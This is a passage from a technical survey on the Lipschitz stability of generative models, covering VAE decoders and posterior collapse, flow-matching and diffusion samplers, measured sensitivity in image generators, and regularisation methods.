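‖g(z) − g(z′)‖ ≥ κ ‖z − z′‖ for all codes z and z′.

Their theorem uses the Fisher divergence, the average squared difference between the gradients of two log densities. By Bayes' rule, the gradients of the log posterior and the log prior differ by the gradient of log p(x|z) with respect to z. For a decoder with Gaussian noise of variance 1, that gradient is J(z)ᵀ(x − g(z)). If J is square and stretches every vector by at least κ, the divergence between prior and posterior is at least

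κ² E‖x − g(z)‖²,

where z is a random code from the prior. A larger κ therefore pushes the posterior away from the prior. A similar result for the KL divergence needs further assumptions.

To build such a decoder, they take a network whose single output is a convex function of the code z, add κ‖z‖²/2 to that output, and use the gradient of the sum as the decoder. The added term contributes κz to the gradient, and convexity keeps the rest of the gradient from cancelling it. The gradient has only as many entries as the code, so for larger outputs they pad it with zeros and apply a second map of the same kind. The overall lower bound is then the product of the two maps' constants. Training time grows with the square of the number of parameters, so the method is hard to scale.

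The table shows some of their results. NLL is the negative log-likelihood (lower is better), and a KL term near zero indicates collapse. A constant of 0 corresponds to an earlier design by Wang, Blei and Cunningham, which rules out only exact collapse.

| Constant of each map | Fashion-MNIST: NLL | KL | Omniglot characters: NLL | KL | Synthetic text: NLL | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary VAE | 258.8 | 0.2 | – | – | 42.56 | 0.01 |
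| 0 | 237.3 | 9.5 | 135.0 | 15.8 | 56.67 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 240.3 | 10.0 | 129.9 | 20.7 | 40.48 | 0.60 |
| 1.5 | 234.4 | 11.0 | 126.5 | 25.2 | 44.50 | 3.80 |
| 5 | 243.7 | 14.3 | 128.4 | 26.2 | 52.34 | 8.13 |

The KL term rises with the constant in every column, as the theory predicts, but the likelihood is best at a moderate value. On Fashion-MNIST, the model sorted clothing into the right categories 64% of the time with a constant of 1.5. With a constant of 5, it did so only 12% of the time, and its images were also poor. Two maps with constant 5 have a combined lower bound of 25, so codes 2 apart must give outputs at least 50 apart. If the outputs are 784 pixels between 0 and 1, they can't be more than 28 apart, which may be why this setting failed.

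### Two-sided conditions near each code

A lower bound over the whole latent space is stricter than necessary. Song, Kim and Lee (2025), in *Toward Architecture-Agnostic Local Control of Posterior Collapse in VAEs*, require only that around each likely code there is a small ball on which

‖z₁ − z₂‖/L(z) ≤ ‖g(z₁) − g(z₂)‖ ≤ L(z) ‖z₁ − z₂‖,

where L(z) may vary from code to code. They encourage this with an extra training loss, ‖e(g(z)) − z‖², which is small if the encoder e can recover a code from the decoder's output. It works with any architecture.

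The next table compares three methods. The first number is the share of latent coordinates whose encoded mean varies noticeably between images, and the second is the KL term. The inverse Lipschitz constant is 0.2.

| Data set | Ordinary VAE | Inverse Lipschitz | Song and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.16, 8.7 | 0.88, 69.6 | 0.66, 14.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.13, 7.1 | 0.72, 54.7 | 0.41, 12.4 |
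| Omniglot | 0.06, 2.3 | 0.93, 26.2 | 0.86, 7.8 |
| CelebA faces | 0.47, 40.9 | 1.00, 336.9 | 1.00, 63.9 |

With the extra loss, the model uses many more latent coordinates than an ordinary VAE does, and its codes stay much closer to the prior than they do under the global constraint. These figures measure how the model uses the latent space, not how good its images are.

The theory behind the method has gaps. The proof that the loss gives a two-sided bound leaves out the encoder's Lipschitz constant. If the decoder is g(z) = z/10 and the encoder is e(x) = 10x, the loss is zero, but the decoder shrinks every distance tenfold, so the theorem's lower bound fails. A correct lower bound would be divided by the encoder's constant. The paper's lower bound on the KL divergence also drops a negative term. With q = 1 + κ²/τ², where κ is the decoder Jacobian's smallest singular value and τ is the standard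 deviation of the output noise, the bound per coordinate should be ½(ln q + 1/q − 1) instead of ½ ln q. For q = 2, that is 0.10 instead of 0.35. The corrected bound is still positive, so the conclusion that such a decoder avoids complete collapse still holds, within the approximation the proof uses.

Preventing collapse can also directly reduce stability. When Song and colleagues added noise to the codes of a deep VAE for photographs of faces, the images varied more after training with their loss. They counted this as a success, but it is a drawback for someone who needs a decoder to tolerate errors in the code.

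A two-sided bound close to 1 also makes a model's latent codes more consistent across retrainings. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) considers networks that produce the same outputs after every retraining. If each decoder changes small distances by a factor of at most 1 + δ in either direction, the latent codes from two trainings agree, after a rotation, reflection or shift, up to an error proportional to √(2δ + δ²). This factor is 0.14 for δ = 0.01 and 1.7 for δ = 1. A decoder that turns a Gaussian into well-separated clusters can't have a δ near 0, but a plain autoencoder's decoder can, because its codes don't have to be Gaussian and can have gaps between the clusters.

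### Ways around the cluster bound

Clusters require a large constant, but it may apply to very few codes. For m = 4, the increasing map has a slope of 2,981 at z = 0 but only 1.6 at the centre of each cluster. The steepest slope on either side of zero falls to about 36 if we exclude the 0.8% of codes within 0.01 of zero, and to 5.4 if we exclude the 8% within 0.1. The 84% of codes that are at least 0.2 from zero therefore have a useful local guarantee that a latent step of 0.1 moves the output by at most 0.54.

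The remaining codes are an unavoidable problem for any decoder. If half the codes decode to one cluster and half to another, the isoperimetric inequality implies that at least 8% of all codes lie within 0.1 of a code for the other cluster. An attacker who can move a code by 0.1 can switch any of these outputs to the other cluster. Random errors are much less harmful in a high-dimensional latent space, because little of the error points towards the boundary. With 100 latent coordinates, a flat boundary and a random error of typical length 0.1, only about 0.3% of outputs would switch.

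Accepting a steep but rarely visited region is therefore reasonable when errors are random, or when only the logarithm of the Lipschitz constant matters, as in compressed sensing. Salmona and colleagues also mention methods that discard generated samples where the Jacobian is large. This removes many of the meaningless outputs between clusters, but codes just outside the discarded region can still be close to a point where the output switches clusters.

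A discrete latent variable removes the need for a steep decoder. If a coin flip selects −m or m and the decoder adds a Gaussian code to it, the decoder's Lipschitz constant is 1 for either result. Kinoshita and colleagues used a mixture of this kind for their image experiments, and other designs use several generators or learn the latent distribution. The difficulty then moves to the step that selects the cluster. In a VAE, the encoder selects it and may select a different one if the image is slightly perturbed, so a guarantee also needs a margin for this selection, as it does for a classifier. If another network produces the clustered codes from Gaussian noise, as in latent diffusion models, the lower bound applies to that network instead.

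## Diffusion and flow models, where many steps multiply

A latent diffusion model runs noise through a network many times to produce a latent code, then decodes it. The generator's Lipschitz constant is therefore at most the constant of the map from noise to codes times the decoder's. Norms in this section are Euclidean.

Flow matching is the easiest of these methods to analyse. Let Z be Gaussian noise and X a training example, such as an image or its latent code. As time t runs from 0 to 1, the mixture (1 − t)Z + tX moves from the noise to the example with velocity X − Z. Mixtures of many different pairs pass through the same point x at time t, and a network learns their average velocity there, v(x, t). To generate an output, a sampler draws a noise vector x at t = 0 and follows dx/dt = v(x, t) until t = 1. Euler's method approximates this path in steps of size h, replacing x with x + h·v(x,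 t) at each step.

A diffusion model instead learns to remove noise. This is equivalent to learning the score, the gradient of the log density of the noisy data. A simple formula turns the score into a velocity, so a deterministic diffusion sampler such as DDIM also follows a velocity field. Other samplers add fresh noise at every step.

### How differences grow from step to step

Let two trajectories x and y follow the same field, and let M(t) be the field's Lipschitz constant in x at time t. The distance r between them grows at a rate of at most ‖v(x, t) − v(y, t)‖, which is at most M(t)r. The logarithm of r therefore grows at a rate of at most M(t), and integrating over time gives

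‖x₁ − y₁‖ ≤ exp(∫₀¹ M(t) dt) ‖x₀ − y₀‖.

This is Grönwall's inequality. For Euler's method, each step has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 + hM, and these constants multiply across steps. In *Stability of Flow Models for Graph Signals*, Schmidt and Mateos (2026) also derive the factor 1 + hM + h²M²/2 for Heun's method, which averages two velocities per step.

The table gives the bounds for a constant M and 50 steps. The last column shows the change in the starting noise at which the continuous-time bound becomes vacuous. It assumes a decoder with constant 20 and 256 × 256 colour images, any two of which are at most 443 apart.

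| M | Continuous time | 50 Euler steps | 50 Heun steps | Vacuous from a noise change of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 8.2 |
| 5 | 148 | 117 | 147 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 22,026 | 9,100 | 20,800 | 0.001 |
| 20 | 4.9 × 10⁸ | 2.0 × 10⁷ | 3.3 × 10⁸ | 5 × 10⁻⁸ |

For comparison, a noise vector with the 4,096 coordinates of an SD-VAE code typically has length 64.

Guidance can make the bound much worse. Many image generators strengthen the effect of a text prompt by combining two velocities, one computed with the prompt and one without. At a guidance scale of 5, the sampler uses five times the first minus four times the second. If each velocity has Lipschitz constant M, the combination can have a constant of up to 9M. For M = 10, the continuous-time bound rises from 22,026 to e⁹⁰, or about 10³⁹.

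A user may also change an input that the network sees at every step, such as a blurred photograph to restore. Hotegni, Sonntag and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz-Controlled Flow Matching for Robust Image Restoration*, bound the effect. If the field has constant M in x and M′ in the photograph, the output moves by at most

(M′/M)(e^M − 1)

times the change in the photograph. For M = 10 and M′ = 1, that factor is 2,203. Lowering M′ alone may therefore not help much, because later steps amplify every small difference.

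### Crediting contraction

Grönwall's bound is exact for the field v = Mx, which stretches every distance by e^M. But as Hotegni and colleagues point out, v = −Mx has the same Lipschitz constant and shrinks every distance by e^M. A one-sided constant distinguishes the two. It is the smallest c(t) for which

(v(x, t) − v(y, t))·(x − y) ≤ c(t) ‖x − y‖² for all x and y.

The left-hand side is half the rate at which the squared distance changes, so the final distance is at most exp(∫₀¹ c(t) dt) times the initial one. For a smooth field with Jacobian J, c(t) is the largest eigenvalue of (J + Jᵀ)/2 over all points. It is at most M(t), and it is negative if the field brings all points closer together.

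For example, suppose each data coordinate is an independent Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. The exact flow multiplies every noise vector by 0.1. The one-sided bound is exactly 0.1, while the ordinary bound is 10.1 because it counts contraction as expansion.

For a sampler with finitely many steps, the stability bound also depends on the ordinary Lipschitz constant M. An Euler step of size h multiplies squared distances by at most 1 + 2hc + h²M², where c is the one-sided Lipschitz constant. For v = −10x over unit time, each of 50 steps multiplies distances by 0.8. With only four steps, each step overshoots zero and multiplies distances by 1.5, so the final distance is about five times the initial one. A contracting field therefore doesn't guarantee that a sampler with few steps is stable.

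### Where the exact field becomes steep

The exact field is the one that minimises the training loss over all possible functions. Its Jacobian has a simple formula. Let C be the covariance of the training examples that could have led to x at time t, each weighted by its probability. Then

J = tC/(1 − t)³ − I/(1 − t).

Uncertainty about the final example makes C large and the field steep.

With a finite training set, the steepness has no limit. Near a training example xᵢ, C is close to zero, and *Explicit Regularization for Flow Matching* (Ruthotto and Treister, 2026) points out that the field is approximately (xᵢ − x)/(1 − t). This field pulls trajectories onto xᵢ more strongly as t approaches 1. Halfway between two examples that are 10 apart, C has variance 25 along the line that joins them, so the slope at t = 0.9 is about 22,500. For models of sequences, *Is Flow Matching Just Trajectory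 Replay for Sequential Data?* (2026) proves an upper bound that grows as the inverse fourth power of the noise scale.

The exact flow for a finite training set therefore sends almost every noise vector to a training example. Two noise vectors can be arbitrarily close and still go to different examples, so the whole map has no finite Lipschitz constant. Trained networks can approach this behaviour when data are scarce. In *Latent Iterative Refinement Flow* (2025), ordinary flow matching on a few face images produced large regions of noise within which every vector gave essentially the same training image, with abrupt changes between regions.

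For a smooth data distribution, Ruthotto and Treister show that the exact velocity approaches x as t approaches 1 wherever the density is continuous and positive, provided the noise has mean zero. Its limiting slope is then 1 instead of infinity.

The field can still be steep earlier. For the equal mixture of N(−m, 1) and N(m, 1) from the last section, the slope at the centre is

m²t(1 − t)/s⁴ + (2t − 1)/s², where s² = (1 − t)² + t².

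For m = 4, this equals 16 halfway through. The second term integrates to zero and the first to m²/2, so the one-sided bound is e^(m²/2), or 2,981. The last section gave this as the minimum for any map from Gaussian noise to this mixture, so the flow achieves the minimum and the bound is exact. Repeated steps help because the field's slope only has to average 8 at the centre to produce a map with a slope of 2,981.

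Narrower clusters need a steeper field. Lobashev, Guskov and colleagues (2025), in *Hessian Geometry of Latent Space in Generative Models*, consider a diffusion model for two clusters at −1 and 1 with standard deviation σ. At the data end, nearby trajectories at the midpoint separate at the rate

(β/2)(1 + (1 − σ²)/σ⁴),

where β sets the speed of the diffusion. With σ = 0.1, that is about 4,950β. The rate goes to infinity as σ goes to zero, but it is finite for every positive σ.

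### Data with a finite constant

For some data distributions, the formula for J gives a finite bound that does not depend on the dimension. Suppose the negative log density curves upwards by at least α in every direction, as it does for a Gaussian with variance 1/α. The argument takes three steps:

1. Knowing x at time t adds t²/(1 − t)² to this curvature. By the Brascamp–Lieb inequality, the variance C in any direction is then at most 1/(α + t²/(1 − t)²).
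2. Substituting this into the formula for J gives c(t) ≤ (t − α(1 − t))/(α(1 − t)² + t²).
3. The numerator is half the derivative of the denominator, so the integral of c from 0 to 1 is at most −½ ln α.

The flow's Lipschitz constant is therefore at most 1/√α in any dimension. With α = 100, this bound is 0.1, the same factor as in the Gaussian example.

Such a density can have only one peak. Stéphanovitch (2026), in *Lipschitz regularity in Flow Matching and Diffusion Models*, allows more by considering densities of the form exp(−u + a), where u curves upwards by at least α and a may be rough. The condition on a is

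|a(x) − a(y)| ≤ K‖x − y‖^β, with β between 0 and 1,

where β is now just an exponent. Under these assumptions, the one-sided constant gives a finite Lipschitz constant for the map from Gaussian noise to the data. Stéphanovitch also proves that N Euler-type steps in d dimensions give a distribution error of order √d/N, up to logarithmic factors. The assumptions exclude heavy tails and data that lie in disconnected regions.

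A finite constant can still be enormous. The two-cluster mixture satisfies Stéphanovitch's condition with α = 1, β = 1 and K = m, so its constant is e^(K²/2), which is about 5 × 10²¹ for K = 10.

Kunkel (2025), in *Distribution estimation via Flow Matching with Lipschitz guarantees*, studies how the noise schedule affects the field's Lipschitz constant. The model stops at a small positive noise level instead of zero, and the schedule determines how quickly the noise shrinks to that level. Kunkel gives conditions on the covariance under which a suitable schedule limits the constant, including for some distributions that are unbounded and not log-concave.

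### From the exact field to a trained network

These theorems describe the exact field, which a trained network only approximates. A close approximation can have a very different slope. For example, adding 0.01·sin(1000x) to a field changes the velocity by at most 0.01 but can change the slope by 10. A finite Lipschitz constant for the exact field therefore does not bound the network's constant. The exact field for a finite training set has an infinite constant, but a network with finite weights has a finite one on any bounded region, because the usual layers do.

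The network's own Lipschitz constant also determines how much its errors matter. Kunkel bounds the distance between the generated and intended distributions by the root-mean-square velocity error times the exponential of the learned field's constant integrated over time. The exponential is sometimes unavoidable. For example, if the true field is 10x and the learned field is 10x + 0.01, trajectories that start at the same point end up 22 apart after one unit of time.

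Samplers that add noise can avoid this exponential when we compare distributions. Girsanov's theorem then bounds the total variation error by a multiple of the accumulated squared error in the velocity. But individual outputs are no more stable. If two runs start from slightly different noise and add the same fresh noise at every step, the added noise cancels in their difference, so the same kind of bound as before applies to its growth.

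*Lipschitz Singularities in Diffusion Models* (2023) proves that diffusion networks often have an infinite Lipschitz constant with respect to time near the clean-data end. This makes large time steps inaccurate, and the paper's remedy lowered the FID of some fast samplers by more than 33%. However, an infinite Lipschitz constant in time does not determine how changes in the starting noise grow. For example, the field v(x, t) = √(1 − t) has infinite slope in time at t = 1, but it moves all points by the same amount, so the distances between them do not change.

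### Measured jumps in image generators

The methods in the section on measurement also work for a whole sampler. To find how a small change w in the starting noise grows, software can track w alongside x, replacing w with w + hJw at every Euler step, which takes one Jacobian-vector product. The final length of w divided by its initial length is a lower estimate of the sampler's Lipschitz constant.

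Lobashev and colleagues looked for jumps by generating many images with a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5, using 50 deterministic DDIM steps, a guidance scale of 5 and one fixed prompt. They chose three random noise vectors and sampled 60,000 points between them on the plane through all three. The software rescaled each sampled vector to the length of typical Gaussian noise, then generated an image from it. They repeated this for two more sets of three vectors.

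The images fell into regions of similar content, which the researchers call phases. Near some boundaries, a tiny change switched the image between a mountain and a lion. Under magnification, a boundary showed similar patterns at every scale, from a spacing of 10⁻⁵ in the mixing weights down to 10⁻⁸, which the researchers give as the limit of 16-bit arithmetic. They describe the boundaries as fractal and the Lipschitz constant as divergent.

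By a rough calculation, the model's Lipschitz constant could be at least about 150,000. At the usual image size of 512 × 512, the noise has 16,384 coordinates, so two random noise vectors are about 181 apart. Changing a mixing weight by 10⁻⁵ then moves the noise by about 0.0018. If the mountain and the lion differ by 0.3 per pixel value, the images are 266 apart, which is about 150,000 times the distance the noise moved.

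That number is large but finite. From a finite sample, we can show that the Lipschitz constant exceeds some value, but we can't distinguish a true jump from a very steep slope. The trained network has a finite constant on any bounded region, so 50 steps of it do too. Rounding may also explain some of the finest patterns. Between 0.5 and 1, 16-bit numbers are about 0.0005 apart. If the software stored the noise in this format, it would round a change of 10⁻⁸ either to zero or to a much larger change.

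The result also depends on how the images are compared. Lobashev and colleagues found the boundaries with CLIP, a network that represents an image by its content. When they trained another network to recover the mixing weights from the pixels, the reconstructed geometry was smooth. Adding a little noise during sampling also smoothed the boundaries found with CLIP.

In a follow-up, *Caffarelli Regularity and Hierarchical Phase Boundaries in Diffusion Model Latent Space*, Lobashev, Guskov and colleagues examined when the boundaries form. At each denoising step, they made small changes to the two mixing weights and computed a pullback metric based on CLIP features. The metric was almost flat at high noise levels. As the noise decreased, coarse boundaries appeared first, and finer ones then divided the regions between them. They attribute this to the noisy data distribution splitting into more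 and more separate peaks. Their theorem approximates the sampler by a sequence of optimal transport maps, which move one distribution to the next at the least total squared distance. It places singularities where the next distribution occupies a nonconvex region. At any positive noise level, Gaussian noise spreads the distribution over the whole space, so the theorem doesn't establish that the trained sampler has true jumps.

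### Newer models and unusual prompts

Liang, Chen and Lai (2026), in *Geometric Decoupling*, studied Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and FLUX.1. They moved the noise slightly along a few random directions and used the changes in the output to approximate part of the Jacobian. From this they computed local scaling, the sum of the logarithms of the singular values, which measures how much the map expands volume. They also computed local complexity, which measures how quickly the most sensitive direction rotates as the noise changes.

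The experiment compared ordinary prompts with impossible ones, such as a chicken with teeth or a melting chair. The table shows the correlation between each quantity and the amount of fine detail that changes when the noise moves in the most sensitive direction.

| Model | Prompts | Local scaling | Local complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Ordinary | 0.84 | 0.41 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Impossible | 0.82 | 0.08 |
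| FLUX.1 | Ordinary | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| FLUX.1 | Impossible | 0.78 | 0.27 |

Liang and colleagues call the drop in the last column geometric decoupling and interpret it as rapid rotation that no longer produces detail. A version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 trained to use fewer steps showed a smaller drop, from 0.34 to 0.16.

They also followed the generated latent code as the noise moved from one random vector to another in 20 steps. Impossible prompts made the path about 18% longer on average. They made the longest of the 20 steps 11% longer, but that step was longer than its counterpart for the matching ordinary prompt in only 57% of pairs. With ordinary prompts, the longest step was only about twice the average. Steps this coarse can't reveal the narrow boundaries that Lobashev and colleagues found.

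Neither local scaling nor local complexity bounds the sampler's Lipschitz constant, and random directions can easily miss the worst one. In a 16,384-dimensional space, 100 random directions typically capture only about 8% of the length of any given direction. The study's evidence also doesn't clearly favor the ratio of local complexity to detail over local scaling for detecting failures. Liang and colleagues report that the ratio distinguishes impossible from ordinary prompts with a score of 0.816, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They say that local scaling alone fails, with 0.199, but reversing its sign gives 0.801.

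In 2026, *Irregularities of Latent Space Geometry in Diffusion Models* extended the evidence of highly sensitive maps beyond Stable Diffusion 1.5 to Wan2.1, a distilled FLUX Klein model and Z-Image Turbo. It also examined the effects of distillation and few-step generation, and looked for the network layers that contribute most to the sensitivity. Using fewer steps reduces the number of factors in the product bound, but the overall map still needs a minimum Lipschitz constant to produce separate clusters.

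*The Spacetime of Diffusion Models* (Karczewski, Heinonen and colleagues) proves that the shortest paths under the ordinary pullback metric of a deterministic diffusion sampler always decode to straight lines in data space, so they carry no information about the shape of the data. The Jacobian's singular values still measure sensitivity, and metrics based on CLIP features avoid the problem.

In *Understanding Latent Diffusability via Fisher Geometry*, Gu, Mardani and colleagues (2026) instead use an average, the mean squared Frobenius norm of the score's Jacobian, as part of their measure of how hard a latent space is for diffusion. They estimate it with Jacobian-vector products. For a Gaussian coordinate with variance s² and added noise of variance τ, this average is 1/(s² + τ)². At τ = 0.01, it is about 1 for s = 1 but 2,500 for s = 0.1, so the score is steep in directions where the codes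 barely vary.

### Training a less sensitive field

Schmidt and Mateos add an upper bound on the field's Lipschitz constant M to the training loss. Their models generate signals on a graph, such as activity in connected brain regions. The network combines each node's value with those of its neighbours, using powers of a matrix that describes the graph. For each eigenvalue of that matrix, a layer reduces to a small weight matrix. The largest spectral norm among these matrices bounds the layer's Lipschitz constant, and the product of the layers' bounds is a bound on M. The eigenvalues only have to be computed once because the graph is fixed during training.

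They tested two-layer networks on an artificial graph with 20 nodes and on brain scans with 360 regions, using 100 Euler steps. At test time, they altered the graph but kept the same starting noise. The penalty made the outputs change less in both tests. It also improved the quality of the artificial signals, and of the brain signals when the graph estimate was poor. The theoretical bounds held but were loose, especially for the brain scans. The researchers attribute the looseness to the product bound on M, the use of M instead of the one-sided constant, and an already loose bound on the effect of changing the graph.

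Hotegni and colleagues trained much larger models to restore damaged 512 × 512 photographs of faces. Their method, LipsFlower, uses approximate spectral normalization and replaces ordinary residual connections with weighted averages. It also searches for small changes in x that alter the velocity most, and penalises the ratio of the change in velocity to the change in x when it exceeds a threshold. It searches at random times during the flow, so training never has to run the whole sampler.

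The next table shows results for 3,000 test images. Gain is the change in the output divided by the change in the damaged photograph. One pair of models starts the flow from the damaged photograph plus noise, while the other pair starts from pure noise and takes the photograph as an input at every step.

| Model | Mean gain | Largest gain | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts from the photograph, ordinary | 0.52 | 1.74 | 37.05 |
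| Starts from the photograph, LipsFlower | 0.47 | 1.16 | 40.77 |
| Starts from noise, ordinary | 0.23 | 0.95 | 40.24 |
| Starts from noise, LipsFlower | 0.26 | 0.56 | 57.04 |

LipsFlower lowered the largest gain in both cases, but it slightly raised the mean gain of the model that starts from noise. PSNR fell by 0.31 decibels for the model that starts from the photograph and by 2.32 decibels for the model that starts from noise. Hotegni and colleagues state that their method gives no global Lipschitz guarantee. The measured gains are weak lower estimates, because each attack used only 40 queries to search 786,432 pixel values.

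*Flow Mesh* (2026) penalises the size of the velocity, but notes that this doesn't directly control the Lipschitz constant. A small velocity can still have a steep slope, as in the earlier example of 0.01·sin(1000x). Penalising the Jacobian's norm targets the slope, but *Learning to evolve by matching velocities* (2026) warns that it can push the field towards a trivial solution. In a small experiment, *Statistical Inference via Generative Models* (2026) found that spectral normalization of the velocity network kept the measured sensitivity low when the data contained outliers.

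Ruthotto and Treister penalise higher derivatives of the velocity field. A penalty on second derivatives is zero for linear fields, including v = x, which the exact velocity approaches at the data end. In one and two dimensions, this penalty prevented the flow from memorising its training data, while penalising the velocity's size did not. They prove that in D dimensions, a penalty on derivatives of order k makes the field depend stably on the training data at all times if 2k > D and the training points are in general position. For codes with 4,096 coordinates, the theorem would require derivatives of order 2,049, so it is impractical for image generators.

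### The missing certificate for a full-size sampler

No full-size image sampler appears to have a nonvacuous Lipschitz certificate. If the decoder's constant is 20, the bound on how much a noise change of 0.1 can alter a 256 × 256 colour image is nonvacuous only when the sampler's constant is below about 222. By Grönwall's inequality, the sampler meets this condition if the velocity field's Lipschitz constant averages 5.4 or less. But a velocity network with the product bound of 7 × 10⁶⁰ from the earlier example of ten residual blocks would give a bound of about 10²⁹⁵⁷ after 50 Euler steps.

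A network whose architecture limits its Lipschitz constant to M could meet the target. With M = 5, the sampler's Lipschitz constant is at most 148. But such a sampler can't reproduce the two-cluster mixture with m = 4, which needs a field whose Lipschitz constant averages at least 8.

Center smoothing, described in the section on VAEs, needs no bound on the network. But certifying each starting noise vector with a million noisy samples, at 50 steps per sample, would take 50 million network evaluations, or 100 million with guidance.
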